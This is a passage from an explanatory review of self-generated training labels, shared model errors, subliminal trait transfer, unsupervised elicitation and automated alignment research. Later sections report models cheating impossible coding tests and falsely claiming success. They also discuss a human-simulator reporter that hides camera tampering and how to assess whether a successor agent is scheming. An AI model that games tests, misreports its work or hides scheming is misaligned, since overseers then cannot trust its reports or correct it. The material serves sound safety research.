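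In their results for general instructions, the remaining bias grew with model size. Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters had none, while those with 7, 14 and 32 billion favoured their own inferior answers by an extra 5, 9 and 12 points. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of stronger models' self-preference is justified because their answers are better. It also found that reasoning at length before the verdict reduces the harmful part, but Roytburg and colleagues found little sign of this with their stricter control.

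When a model grades only its own answers, a general bias toward its own work matters less, because adding the same bonus to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But the bonus matters when the model keeps every answer above a fixed score, or when its answers are compared with another model's. Even among its own answers, a model may favour those most typical of it.

Training can also change the grader. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) compares a model graded by its current version, which changes during training, with one graded by its original version. Both started from the same corrupted labels, so the first round did about the same damage to each. In later rounds, their performance diverged more when the first labels were less faithful, which suggests that a changing grader can carry early errors forward.

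Agreement can also make a grader better. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) trained Qwen3 models to choose the better of two answers, using each model's current votes and past labels as the target. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 after similar training on human labels. The order of the answers also affected its choices less. But reordering the answers, like the swap check for addition, exposes only errors that depend on order, so it would miss a grader's preference for a familiar style.

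### Traits that pass through filtered data

A trait can also reach a new model through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards every output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A student model trains on the rest without seeing the instruction, and sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

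The filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data in the original experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). It still misses the trait because it checks for meaning or bad formatting, while the trait lies in small shifts in which numbers the teacher chooses. In ordinary prose, a trait can pass to the student even when the text contradicts it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes students trained on faithful paraphrases by a teacher with a favourite animal. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

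A short calculation shows why teacher and student usually need a common origin. Suppose that the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has weights $\theta+\delta$, where the small change $\delta$ carries the trait. On a prompt $x$, their outputs differ by about $J_x\delta$, where $J_x$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small step of training the student to match the teacher (with squared error and step size $\alpha$) changes its weights by $\alpha J_x^\top J_x\delta$. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

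$$\delta^\top\big(\alpha J_x^\top J_x\,\delta\big)=\alpha\,\|J_x\delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves toward that change whenever their outputs differ, whatever the prompt is about. This calculation applies only if the two models started from the same weights, and it covers only one small training step. It also assumes a change in the teacher's weights, whereas most experiments give the teacher its trait through a prompt. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt acts like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector.

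In the same paper, a Qwen student trained on number data from an OLMo teacher named cats, dogs and tigers no more often than before training. The risk is therefore greatest for bootstrapped labels, where the teacher is the model itself or an earlier version of it.

Whether the effect appears depends heavily on training details. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The size of these matrices, called the rank, made a large difference. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

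The result also depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. A failed replication may therefore have used the wrong rank or prompt, and a successful one may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

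Africa and Mani had planned to include subliminal learning as a fifth fault, but fewer than 20% of their 25 attempts produced a measurable preference. According to their description, the training examples gave "owl" as the answer outright, so these failures may be weak evidence about the original experiment. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports large variation between traits. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new training tasks it tried, so the effect isn't limited to lists of numbers.

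A grader can pass on a trait without writing anything the student reads. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small models write lists of invented words or numbers. The grader, a copy of the same model with a favourite animal, rewarded the lists to which it assigned the highest probability. For each pair of animals, Kim and Choi trained one student with each animal's grader and compared the students' preferences.

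Of 48 combinations of model, grader, type of list and animal pair, 17 showed a clear shift toward the grader's animal. When Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two graders' scores, the shift disappeared. The graders had favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal.

The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in many cases the students' actual answers did not change. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the grader came from a different model family. They also found that graders that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive replies could pass some undesirable dispositions on to a student's answers.

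## What outside evidence can expose a shared error?

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that trained on its own majority-vote answers to AIME25, a set of competition problems. Nearly all of these majority votes were wrong throughout training, yet agreement among the model's answers approached 100% as its accuracy fell to zero.

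Exposing a shared error takes evidence from outside the model, such as a second model's answer, a program's output or an expert's judgment. Each of these can also be wrong. A check improves a set of labels only if it accepts a smaller share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones, so its mistakes need to be on different questions from the model's.

### Reading a second model's internal states

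Tan and colleagues' best error detector was a probe of the model's own activations, and even that did worse on self-consistent errors. They therefore added a second probe. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a different model to read, recorded that model's activations, and trained a probe on those. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{second}}.$$

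They chose $\lambda$ by trying values between 0 and 1 on held-out answers. On self-consistent errors, the second model helped in all 16 comparisons. The average AUROC scores over four models and two datasets were:

| Where the probes' training data came from | Own states only | With a second model |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| The other dataset | 0.75 | 0.83 |

At 0.83, the combined probe still rates a self-consistent error above a correct answer about one time in six.

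Part of the gain may come from using a better model. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama3.1-70B raised the score to 0.879, and adding Qwen2.5-72B instead raised it to 0.869. But with Qwen2.5-72B the best $\lambda$ was 1, so the combined probe ignored the 7B model's states. The results with smaller second models are better evidence that a different view itself helps. A probe of the 3-billion-parameter Llama3.2 scored only 0.813 alone, but adding it to the original raised the score to 0.845. Adding a Qwen model of the same size gave 0.836. These differences are small and come from one dataset.

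The second model can help where it has the fact right, or at least represents the false answer differently, but not much where both models learned the same falsehood. Both probes also need gold labels for training, so the method gets more use out of existing gold labels but doesn't replace them.

### How often do two models make the same mistake?

A simpler check is to ask the second model the same question and keep the label only if the answers match. On questions where the first model repeats an error, let $w$ be the chance that the second model is also wrong, and $s$ the chance that, when it is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. The check then keeps the wrong label with probability $ws$.

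Most of the results on cross-model correlation that seem to conflict measure different parts of this product. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B also consistently made 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, which is close to a measurement of $ws$. A single answer from Llama would match somewhat more often, because the 9.6% counts only errors that Llama repeated every time. The large-scale comparisons measure $s$. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard of four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

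If $s$ is 60%, then $ws$ equals 9.6% when $w$ is 16%, so both kinds of result can hold at once.

The effect on a training set depends mostly on $w$. In the thousand-question example, the agreement filter left 174 correct labels and 97 wrong ones. Suppose now that each question has four options, and that a second model gives the right answer on 80% of the ordinary questions. Keeping only the labels that it confirms leaves 139 correct ones and the following:

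| Second model wrong on the misconception questions ($w$) | Same wrong answer when wrong ($s$) | Wrong labels kept | Wrong share (36% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 60% | 9 | 6% |
| 16% | 87% | 13 | 9% |
| 80% | 60% | 46 | 25% |
| 80% | 87% | 67 | 33% |

More accurate models make more similar errors. According to the regression in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two HELM models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for average models. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. A strong second model can still confirm fewer errors than a weak one, because accuracy also lowers $w$. A weak model with $w$ and $s$ both at 50% would confirm 25% of the errors, while a strong one with $w$ at 15% and $s$ at 75% would confirm 11%. But as the first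 model improves too, more of its remaining errors are on questions that strong models get wrong, so $w$ rises along with $s$.

The same arithmetic applies when one model grades another by comparing the other's answers with its own. The grader passes errors it shares and fails correct answers to questions it gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

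The 87% agreement among failing models in Manrique and colleagues' test of Colombian law also measures $s$, but its baseline is unclear. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help seems too strong. They base it on the vote of all 15 models scoring below the best single model, but the vote's 84.3% was well above the average model's 74.6%, and it beat 11 of the 15. Fifteen independent voters of average accuracy would have scored about 98%, so shared errors eliminated most of the potential gain, but not all. Identifying the best model also took 305 gold labels. Someone without any would have done better to trust the vote than to choose a model at random.

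Some of the shared errors in that test came from missing information or faulty questions, not misconceptions. Of the ten hardest questions, two referred to a document that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling that probably came after their training data ended, and another had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)". A mistake in an answer key would also inflate $s$, because two models that both answer correctly would count as agreeing on a wrong answer. Such mistakes may explain part of the link between accuracy and similar errors.

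The correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is between forecast errors, where each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would make identical errors, so their errors would correlate perfectly even though neither had a misconception. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted, rather than shared misconceptions.

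That study also gives a reason to doubt that human labels are independent evidence. Before ChatGPT launched, human forecasters leaned too high or too low on much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence. But models learn from what people write, and labelers who share a popular misconception will confirm it when a model repeats it.

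### Running the solution as a program

A computer executes a program the same way whatever any model believes about the answer. In the method of Liao and colleagues, a solution counts as verified if its answer matches the output of its checking program. In the main setting, each verified solution gets five votes instead of one. Suppose that the right answer has $n_c$ votes, of which a share $v_c$ are verified, and the leading wrong answer has $n_w$ votes, of which a share $v_w$ are verified. The right answer wins if

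$$n_c(1+4v_c)>n_w(1+4v_w).$$

The method counts a solution that passes the program's check as five votes and one that fails as one. If 12 solutions are correct and 40 share a wrong answer, the right answer wins by 52 votes to 48 when 10 of the correct solutions and 2 of the wrong ones pass. It loses by 52 to 56 if 4 of the wrong ones pass instead. The method can overcome a lead of at most five to one, and it can't produce a correct label when no solution is correct. A self-consistent error therefore remains as a label even when the program exposes it, unless a separate rule discards labels that fail the check.

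The checks changed the winning answer on 5.4% of problems from AIME 2024, 10.8% from AMC (an easier competition) and 12.9% from MATH-500. Liao and colleagues do not report how many of these changes were corrections, so the figures are upper limits on the share of problems where a check overturned a false majority. On AIME, a small mathematics model was right only about a fifth of the time even after training, so the checks probably left most of its false majorities in place.

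Training improved in all 15 comparisons with plain voting. The small mathematics model gained five points on AIME, which is only one and a half problems on a 30-problem test. A checking model that judged solutions without executing code added 2.5 points, half of that gain. However, two larger models gained nearly as much when they wrote their own checking programs as when a separate model wrote them, so execution can help without a second model's knowledge.

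The checkers were poor, with about 73% accuracy on solutions from the model being trained. If that figure comes from AIME, a checker that rejected everything would have scored higher. Their low accuracy may be why giving verified solutions extra votes worked better than discarding every unverified one. Training with a checker of only 0.5 billion parameters averaged 14.3% across three benchmarks, below the 15.7% from plain voting. Some of the programs this checker wrote just printed the proposed answer without calculating anything.

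To guard against shared misreadings, Liao and colleagues told the checker to recompute the answer from the problem statement and treat the solution only as a hint. But recomputing can repeat the error if the model has learned a wrong rule. For example, if it has learned that overtime always pays double, its payroll program will multiply every overtime hour by two without making a calculation error.

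### Asking the question in other words

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used rewording to produce labels. A larger model rephrased each mathematics problem, and the model in training answered each version eight times. The majority answer to each version then became the label for the other.

If the model's majority answers to the two versions of a problem differ, at least one answer is wrong. An agreement filter could drop the problem. Swapping the labels keeps it and trains the model on each version using the other version's majority answer. When only one majority answer is right, the version that produced it gets the wrong label and the other version gets the right one.

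For Qwen3-8B trained on the MATH dataset, the results were:

| Training labels | MATH-500 | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes on the original problems | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% |
| Majority votes on both versions, not swapped | 80.2% | 93.5% | 49.7% |
| Majority votes on both versions, swapped | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% |
| Gold labels | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% |

Nearly all the improvement on grade-school problems came from training on twice as many problems. Swapping the labels added about a point on the harder tests.

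Training with swapped labels stayed stable on MATH, where plain voting collapsed. But it collapsed on DAPO, the larger set of problems on which other groups saw majority-vote training fail. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MATH problems are easier to rephrase in varied ways. Swapping also doesn't prevent the easiest form of reward hacking, because a model that answers 0 to everything gives the same answer to both versions of a problem.

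According to the paper, the labels still come from the model in training. Its second method takes the votes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which makes it harder for the model to change its own labels. This method stayed stable on both datasets, but the copy starts with the same errors as the model.

Rewording a question can expose an error that depends on the wording, such as a misread clause or a misleading name, but not the error in the payroll clerk's rule, because the clerk will pay double however the question is phrased.

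### Teaching a checker what is right

A checker can also learn from examples, but those examples need labels. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) has a model check its own candidate answers on problems where the majority is weak, and skips the problem if none of them passes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TRUER* that the model learned to check by treating strong majorities as correct.

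A checker trained on labels with strong majorities learns the errors in those labels. In the thousand-question example, these labels include 174 correct ones and 97 wrong ones, so the checker trains on 97 examples that treat the misconception as correct. It may then accept the same misconception on problems where the model's answers were still split, and turn a weak majority into a firm wrong label.

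Shen and colleagues trained their checkers on a small set of gold labels instead. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 64 solutions to each of 100 problems with known answers. A Qwen3-4B checker learned to score these solutions, with extra weight on wrong answers that had won the vote and right ones that had lost it. The checker's weights then stayed fixed while Llama trained on 370 other problems without gold labels. For each problem, the checker examined the most common answer and, if it rejected that, the second most common. If it rejected both, no solution received a reward.

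With plain voting, 29% of the solutions that earned a reward during training were wrong. With the checker, 3% were. The same checker also worked on AMC problems, for which it had seen no gold labels, and cut the wrong share from 48% to 7%. (These figures come from separate training runs, so the solutions differed as well as the rewards.)

Llama's work was also checked by a model that was better at math. Before this training, Qwen3-4B got 65% of the AMC problems right and Llama 12%. Other results show the effect of the gold labels more clearly. In a test on a fixed set of solutions, training a checker on gold labels cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52% to 18%. When one copy of Qwen3-4B checked another on AMC problems, the share of rewards that matched the gold rewards rose from 87.7% to 97.7%. On the hardest level of MATH problems, it rose only from 87.8% to 89.9%, so the benefit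 may shrink as problems get harder.

Better rewards also produced better models. Over three training runs on AMC problems, a smaller Qwen model averaged 55.4% with plain votes, 60.0% with a checker and 64.7% with gold labels.

### How many gold labels does an audit need?

Gold labels can also test a finished set of bootstrapped labels directly. Suppose that one misconception has spoiled a share $f$ of them. The chance that a random sample of $n$ labels includes at least one of its errors is

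$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If an error affects 1% of labels, checking 300 random labels against outside evidence gives a $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one instance. For an error that affects a small fraction $f$ of labels, a 95% chance takes about $3/f$ checks, however large the training set is.

An auditor who finds one of these errors may still miss the pattern. The 300 checks will include three of them on average, but the auditor needs about 630 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least three. If another 10% of the labels are wrong for unrelated reasons, the 300 checks will also include about 30 other errors. Someone has to read all the errors and notice that several involve overtime.

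The sample must also be random, and in practice people check what they can. The formula uses the error's frequency among the cases that could end up in the sample:

| Share of the checkable cases that the error affects | Chance of meeting it in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.99% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

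Suppose experts can easily check 80% of the cases, and the error affects 0.1% of those but 4.6% of the harder 20%. The error still affects 1% of all labels, but 300 checks of easy cases have only a 26% chance of finding it. If those checks find no errors of any kind, the auditor can be fairly confident that at most 1% of the easy labels are wrong, but the checks provide no direct evidence about the hard labels. In the worst case, all the hard labels are wrong, and the error rate of the whole set is nearly 21%.

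Models usually make more mistakes on the problems that experts also find hard to check. When experts can check these hard cases, doing so is usually worth the effort. In this example, 64 checks of hard cases would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one error as 2,995 checks of easy ones.

Experts make mistakes too. The legal question with the option "thirty percent (10%)" had passed review by a legal assistant, a specialist and a committee. If 1% of the gold labels are wrong, an audit of 300 items will produce about three false alarms, as many as the real errors it is meant to find. Experts can resolve the false alarms by checking those items again, but the audit cannot detect a misconception they share with the model.

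### Without gold labels

When nobody has gold labels for the questions, running a program provides the most useful outside evidence, because its output doesn't depend on how many models share a belief. This works only for questions that someone can turn into a program or a measurement, and only if they interpret the question correctly.

The next source of outside evidence is a second model, preferably a stronger one with different training data. If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so the label should be dropped. Agreement is weaker evidence, and it weakens further as both models improve and their remaining errors become more alike. The transfer from MATH to AMC problems suggests that a few hundred gold labels from a related subject can make the second model a better checker, but the transfer may not extend to harder questions.

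Rephrasing ranks below both because it varies only the wording. It is still worth doing because it takes little effort and removes some real errors. A checker trained on the model's own consensus ranks last, since it can increase confidence in a misconception without adding evidence. A random audit is the most dependable source when experts can supply the answers, but it doesn't help here.

This order changes for questions that no program can settle, such as whether a reply flatters its reader. The second model is then the best source available, but its own training may have led it to favor the same flattery.

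## Can self-generated labels supervise judgements that people cannot check?

An audit works only if somebody knows the right answers. When an AI system produces a long piece of research, or behaves well through hundreds of tests, people may be unable to tell whether the research is sound or whether the good behaviour would continue outside the tests. The model's judgements may be more accurate than theirs. Unsupervised elicitation is an attempt to use information already in the model without human labels, and its best results are good enough to take seriously.

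### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* presents a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict one another. Suppose that a set $D$ contains claims $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$ of true or false. The method gives the whole set the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

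To compute each probability, the model reads all the other claims with their labels and predicts the missing label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked true, and $\alpha$ is a weight.

Even 100 claims allow more than $10^{30}$ sets of labels, so the method looks for a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
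2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions that this causes.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The search can revise early labels later. Starting from eight wrong labels therefore reduced a small Llama model's accuracy only moderately.

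The researchers used the labels to train or prompt Llama models and compared them with labels from outside:

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a grade-school maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human annotator per pair) |
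| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) |

The blog posts matter most here, because people are bad at this task. Five annotators got only 60% of the test pairs right.

The researchers also tried the method on a commercial model. The base version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used those labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained an assistant to earn high scores from it. They trained a second assistant the same way, using production-grade human labels. On average the two did equally well, though the first did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But another of Anthropic's reward models, built on Claude 4 Opus, judged them, so the comparison can't rule out a fault that the Claude models share.

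Later work makes the Llama results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) came close to those results with methods that need much less compute. When the task was comparing replies, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of a prompt with gold-labelled examples. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of task it was. On the maths and reply tasks, training on the model's first guesses, with contradictions removed, worked almost as well as training on gold labels.

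The other methods also performed similarly to gold labels only when there was little training data. With the full training sets, which were more than ten times larger, gold labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points. The other methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing internal coherence maximization. In their run on the reply task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with gold labels could have stopped the search at the peak, but the method is meant for people who don't have such labels.

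The method also needs the model to find the right concept without help. The researchers who proposed it tested this with pairs of poems, labelling the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one. The model did no better than chance, because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

### What else is consistent?

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives an example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. The rule against contradictions requires one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The search picks the set that favours honesty and correct code because the model already associates both with harmlessness. If a model had learned to regard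 cheating on tests as harmless, the labels in a different set would predict one another best, and that set would contain no contradictions either.

An older method makes the same gap easy to prove. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth in a model's internal activations. They turned each yes/no question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". A small probe read the activations for each and produced probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the statement was true. Training minimised

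$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from setting both to one half. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for probes trained on gold labels. When a prompt full of wrong answers cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, its probe stayed above 80%.

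Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that any yes/no property of a question can satisfy the formula, whether or not it relates to truth. Let $h$ be such a property, for example whether the question has an even number of words, with $h$ equal to 1 or 0. Set $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. The first term is then $[h-h]^2=0$ and the second is $\min\{h,1-h\}^2=0$. A probe that only detects whether the number of words is even therefore gets a perfect score.

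The proof doesn't say which probe training will find, so Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran experiments. They ended each prompt about a film review with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Simple clustering methods then sorted the reviews by that word, as did many of the contrast-consistent probes, and accuracy on the reviews themselves fell to chance. In a more natural version, the prompt mentioned that Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. (They may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, as the paper concedes.)

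A subtler test included no opinion on the item being judged. The worked examples showed Alice answering correctly on every topic except companies, where she gave wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answers about companies that Alice would have given. The clustering methods mostly answered the questions about companies correctly.

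*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this matters for safety. In its example, a model predicts what a set of cameras will show. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine, and the model uses information about the tampering to make its predictions. A second component, the reporter, is trained to answer questions about what really happened, using cases that people understand. One reporter that fits the training data translates the information the model uses into answers. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, and nobody can supply labels for those cases.

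Penalising the simulator is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reward for answers that depend closely on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities that a person would consider plausible.

Internal coherence maximization uses no human labels, which removes one reason for a model to learn what people would say. Its demand that labels predict one another also rules out most arbitrary properties, because a model can't easily infer from examples that the number of words is what counts. But a language model learns from human writing and must be good at predicting what people believe. Suppose that it can fill in a missing label with 95% confidence when the others record popular belief, and with 90% confidence when they record the truth. Over 100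 claims, the popular labels lead by

$$100\,(\ln 0.95-\ln 0.90)\approx5.4,$$

which amounts to odds of more than 200 to 1. Over 1,000 claims, the odds are about $10^{23}$ to 1. If the two confidences were the other way round, the truth would win by the same margin. More data makes the search surer of whichever labelling the model finds easier to predict, just as more samples make a vote surer of the most frequent answer.

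Collin Burns suggested that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and then pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model predicts internet text better if it tracks what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth.

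### Tests with a competing signal

This problem doesn't show up on most benchmarks because the right answer is also the most obvious pattern in the data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) introduces datasets where another pattern is more obvious than the right answer.

They started with grade-school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked Llama 3.1 8B to tell them apart. In one version, the prompt also mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in a random solution cost most of them less than 5 points, and a change of tense less than 2. The damage therefore depended on how prominent the distraction was to the model, and somebody's opinion was very prominent.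 (This resembles the experiment in which a weak label inside the prompt stopped students from correcting their teacher.)

An agreeing character is easy to spot and remove, but Canavan and colleagues also tested a distraction that occurs naturally. They used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which have uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When prompted for political leaning, every method produced labels that matched it better than accuracy. When prompted for accuracy, every method except some of the ensembles still produced labels that matched political leaning better. In a similar test on comments from news sites, most methods sorted the comments by toxicity at least as well as by sexual explicitness, even when prompted for explicitness.

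A third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no factual answer. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and uncertain ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths, so 50% would mean a method was equally confident about both. Every unsupervised method, and every method trained only on easy labelled data, stayed below 60%, although some were good at judging the maths. Some had only learned to tell maths from politics. According to the researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a model repeatedly prompted with its own previous labels ended up marking every politically liberal answer correct.

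The error lies in treating a contested question as settled. This is an error of values rather than a misconception, so a fact-checker could not correct the labels.

Ensembles, which combine many probes in the hope that at least some have found the right concept, helped a little. One kind adds probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the group on most examples. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations avoided tracking political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, but didn't solve the problem with the news comments. Like voting, ensembles help only when the probes' errors differ.

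The other remedy adds labels for easy questions, in this case which of two numbers is larger. Political views don't affect the answers, so the labels could steer a probe towards truth and away from opinion. They sometimes did, but not reliably. A concept that separates true from false statements about numbers may not separate true from false political statements.

Contrast-consistent search doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so Canavan and colleagues used gold labels to choose the better end, which made these tests easier. The tests were also harder than they could have been, because the models had to answer without working through the problem first. The models were small by current standards, and internal coherence maximization was too slow to include, so the researchers used a faster method that had produced labels of similar accuracy. A stronger model with time to reason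 might separate accuracy from politics, but nobody has published that test.

### How honest research agents could still mislead

Laboratories hope to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of agents studies the next. Their research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is low enough, the new agent joins the research and helps to assess its own successor. This is the self-training loop on a larger scale, with research findings in place of labels.

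Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could end with everyone confident in a dangerous system, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

They first argue that expert opinion can be systematically wrong for a long time, and that whether an experiment on a small model tells us anything about a large one is a matter of opinion. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely accepted without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible "aether". An agent that learns from expert approval will learn such mistakes too.

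Training for approval also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose that 100 pieces of research each contain one flaw. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 obvious flaws but only 10% of the 20 subtle ones, so 8 obvious flaws and 18 subtle ones get through. If the agents then learn to produce work like the work that passed, subtle flaws make up 69% of the flaws in the next batch, and 95% after another round of review. The research improves, since the total falls from 100 flaws to 26 and then to 17, but almost all the remaining flaws are of the kind that reviewers usually miss.

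Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a secret test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test can see.

Human scientists often catch one another's errors because they have different training and different hunches. Copies of one agent share their weights, and even different agents share much of their training data. Results on panels of models support this part of the argument well, since nine judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes. Nobody has measured how far the same holds for long research projects, and human researchers share fashions and assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that this sharing may make AI research more correlated than human research.

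No single experiment can show that an agent is safe, so someone has to combine many uncertain results. To do this properly, they must know how correlated the results are. If they misjudge the correlation, they can reach a badly wrong answer even when each paper is sound.

In most sciences, people correct a wrong conclusion when it later causes trouble. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable systems can't rely on this, because the trouble might be a catastrophe. Agents doing this research would have to judge well the first time, and approval from fallible people can't teach them to. That leaves two options. Agents might learn from tasks that people can check and apply the skill to tasks that people can't. Or people might break a hard judgement into easier parts (scalable oversight), although some parts would still need judgement and someone would have to combine correlated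 answers.

The paper's evidence from existing models supports its starting point more than its conclusion. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both. These failures show that training can reward the appearance of success. But people caught them easily, and the paper's argument is about errors that people don't catch.

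### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each find evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but we can use made-up ones to illustrate how much sharing a theory matters.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test for scheming that found nothing. If the agent is not scheming, a test finds nothing 90% of the time. If the agent is scheming and the theory behind the test is right, the test finds nothing only 30% of the time. If the theory is wrong, the test finds nothing 90% of the time whether or not the agent is scheming. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

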